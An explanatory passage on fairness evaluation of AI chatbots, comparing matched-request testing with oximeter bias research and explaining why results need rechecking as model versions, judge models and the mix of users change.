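Evaluators can avoid deciding what is harmful or true by measuring only whether a model treats matched requests alike. Alseelawi and Aljumaily do this, and leave out questions on which serious sources dispute the facts. This approach lets people with opposing views accept the same test. But a model that insults two groups equally would pass, so evaluators also need to measure how good the answers are.

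AI systems also change faster than medical devices. In the US, a manufacturer that significantly changes an oximeter's algorithm generally has to submit the device to the FDA again. Chatbot developers often release new versions within months, and a fairness result for one version may not hold for the next. In October 2026, the FDA's draft was still not final after 21 months, which is longer than many chatbot versions stay in use.

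A new version can make the reference less accurate too. If a chatbot starts to write longer or more casual answers, a judge model may make different mistakes on them, so the evaluator has to check it again. The mix of users also changes. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations in one language and 4% in another. If the second language grows from 5% to 20% of all conversations, the overall rate of harmful advice rises from 1.15% to 1.6%, although the rate in each language stays the same. Evaluators should therefore repeat the main analysis for every major version and regularly update the test sample.

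AI evaluators have an advantage over medical researchers because they can give a model the same request in two dialects, or with two names, and compare the answers. Oximeter researchers can't change a patient's skin colour and repeat the reading. The closest they have come is comparing readings from dark and pale patches of skin on a pig. Matched requests rule out many other explanations for a gap, but real users from different groups also ask about different things, so evaluators still need to test with real conversations.
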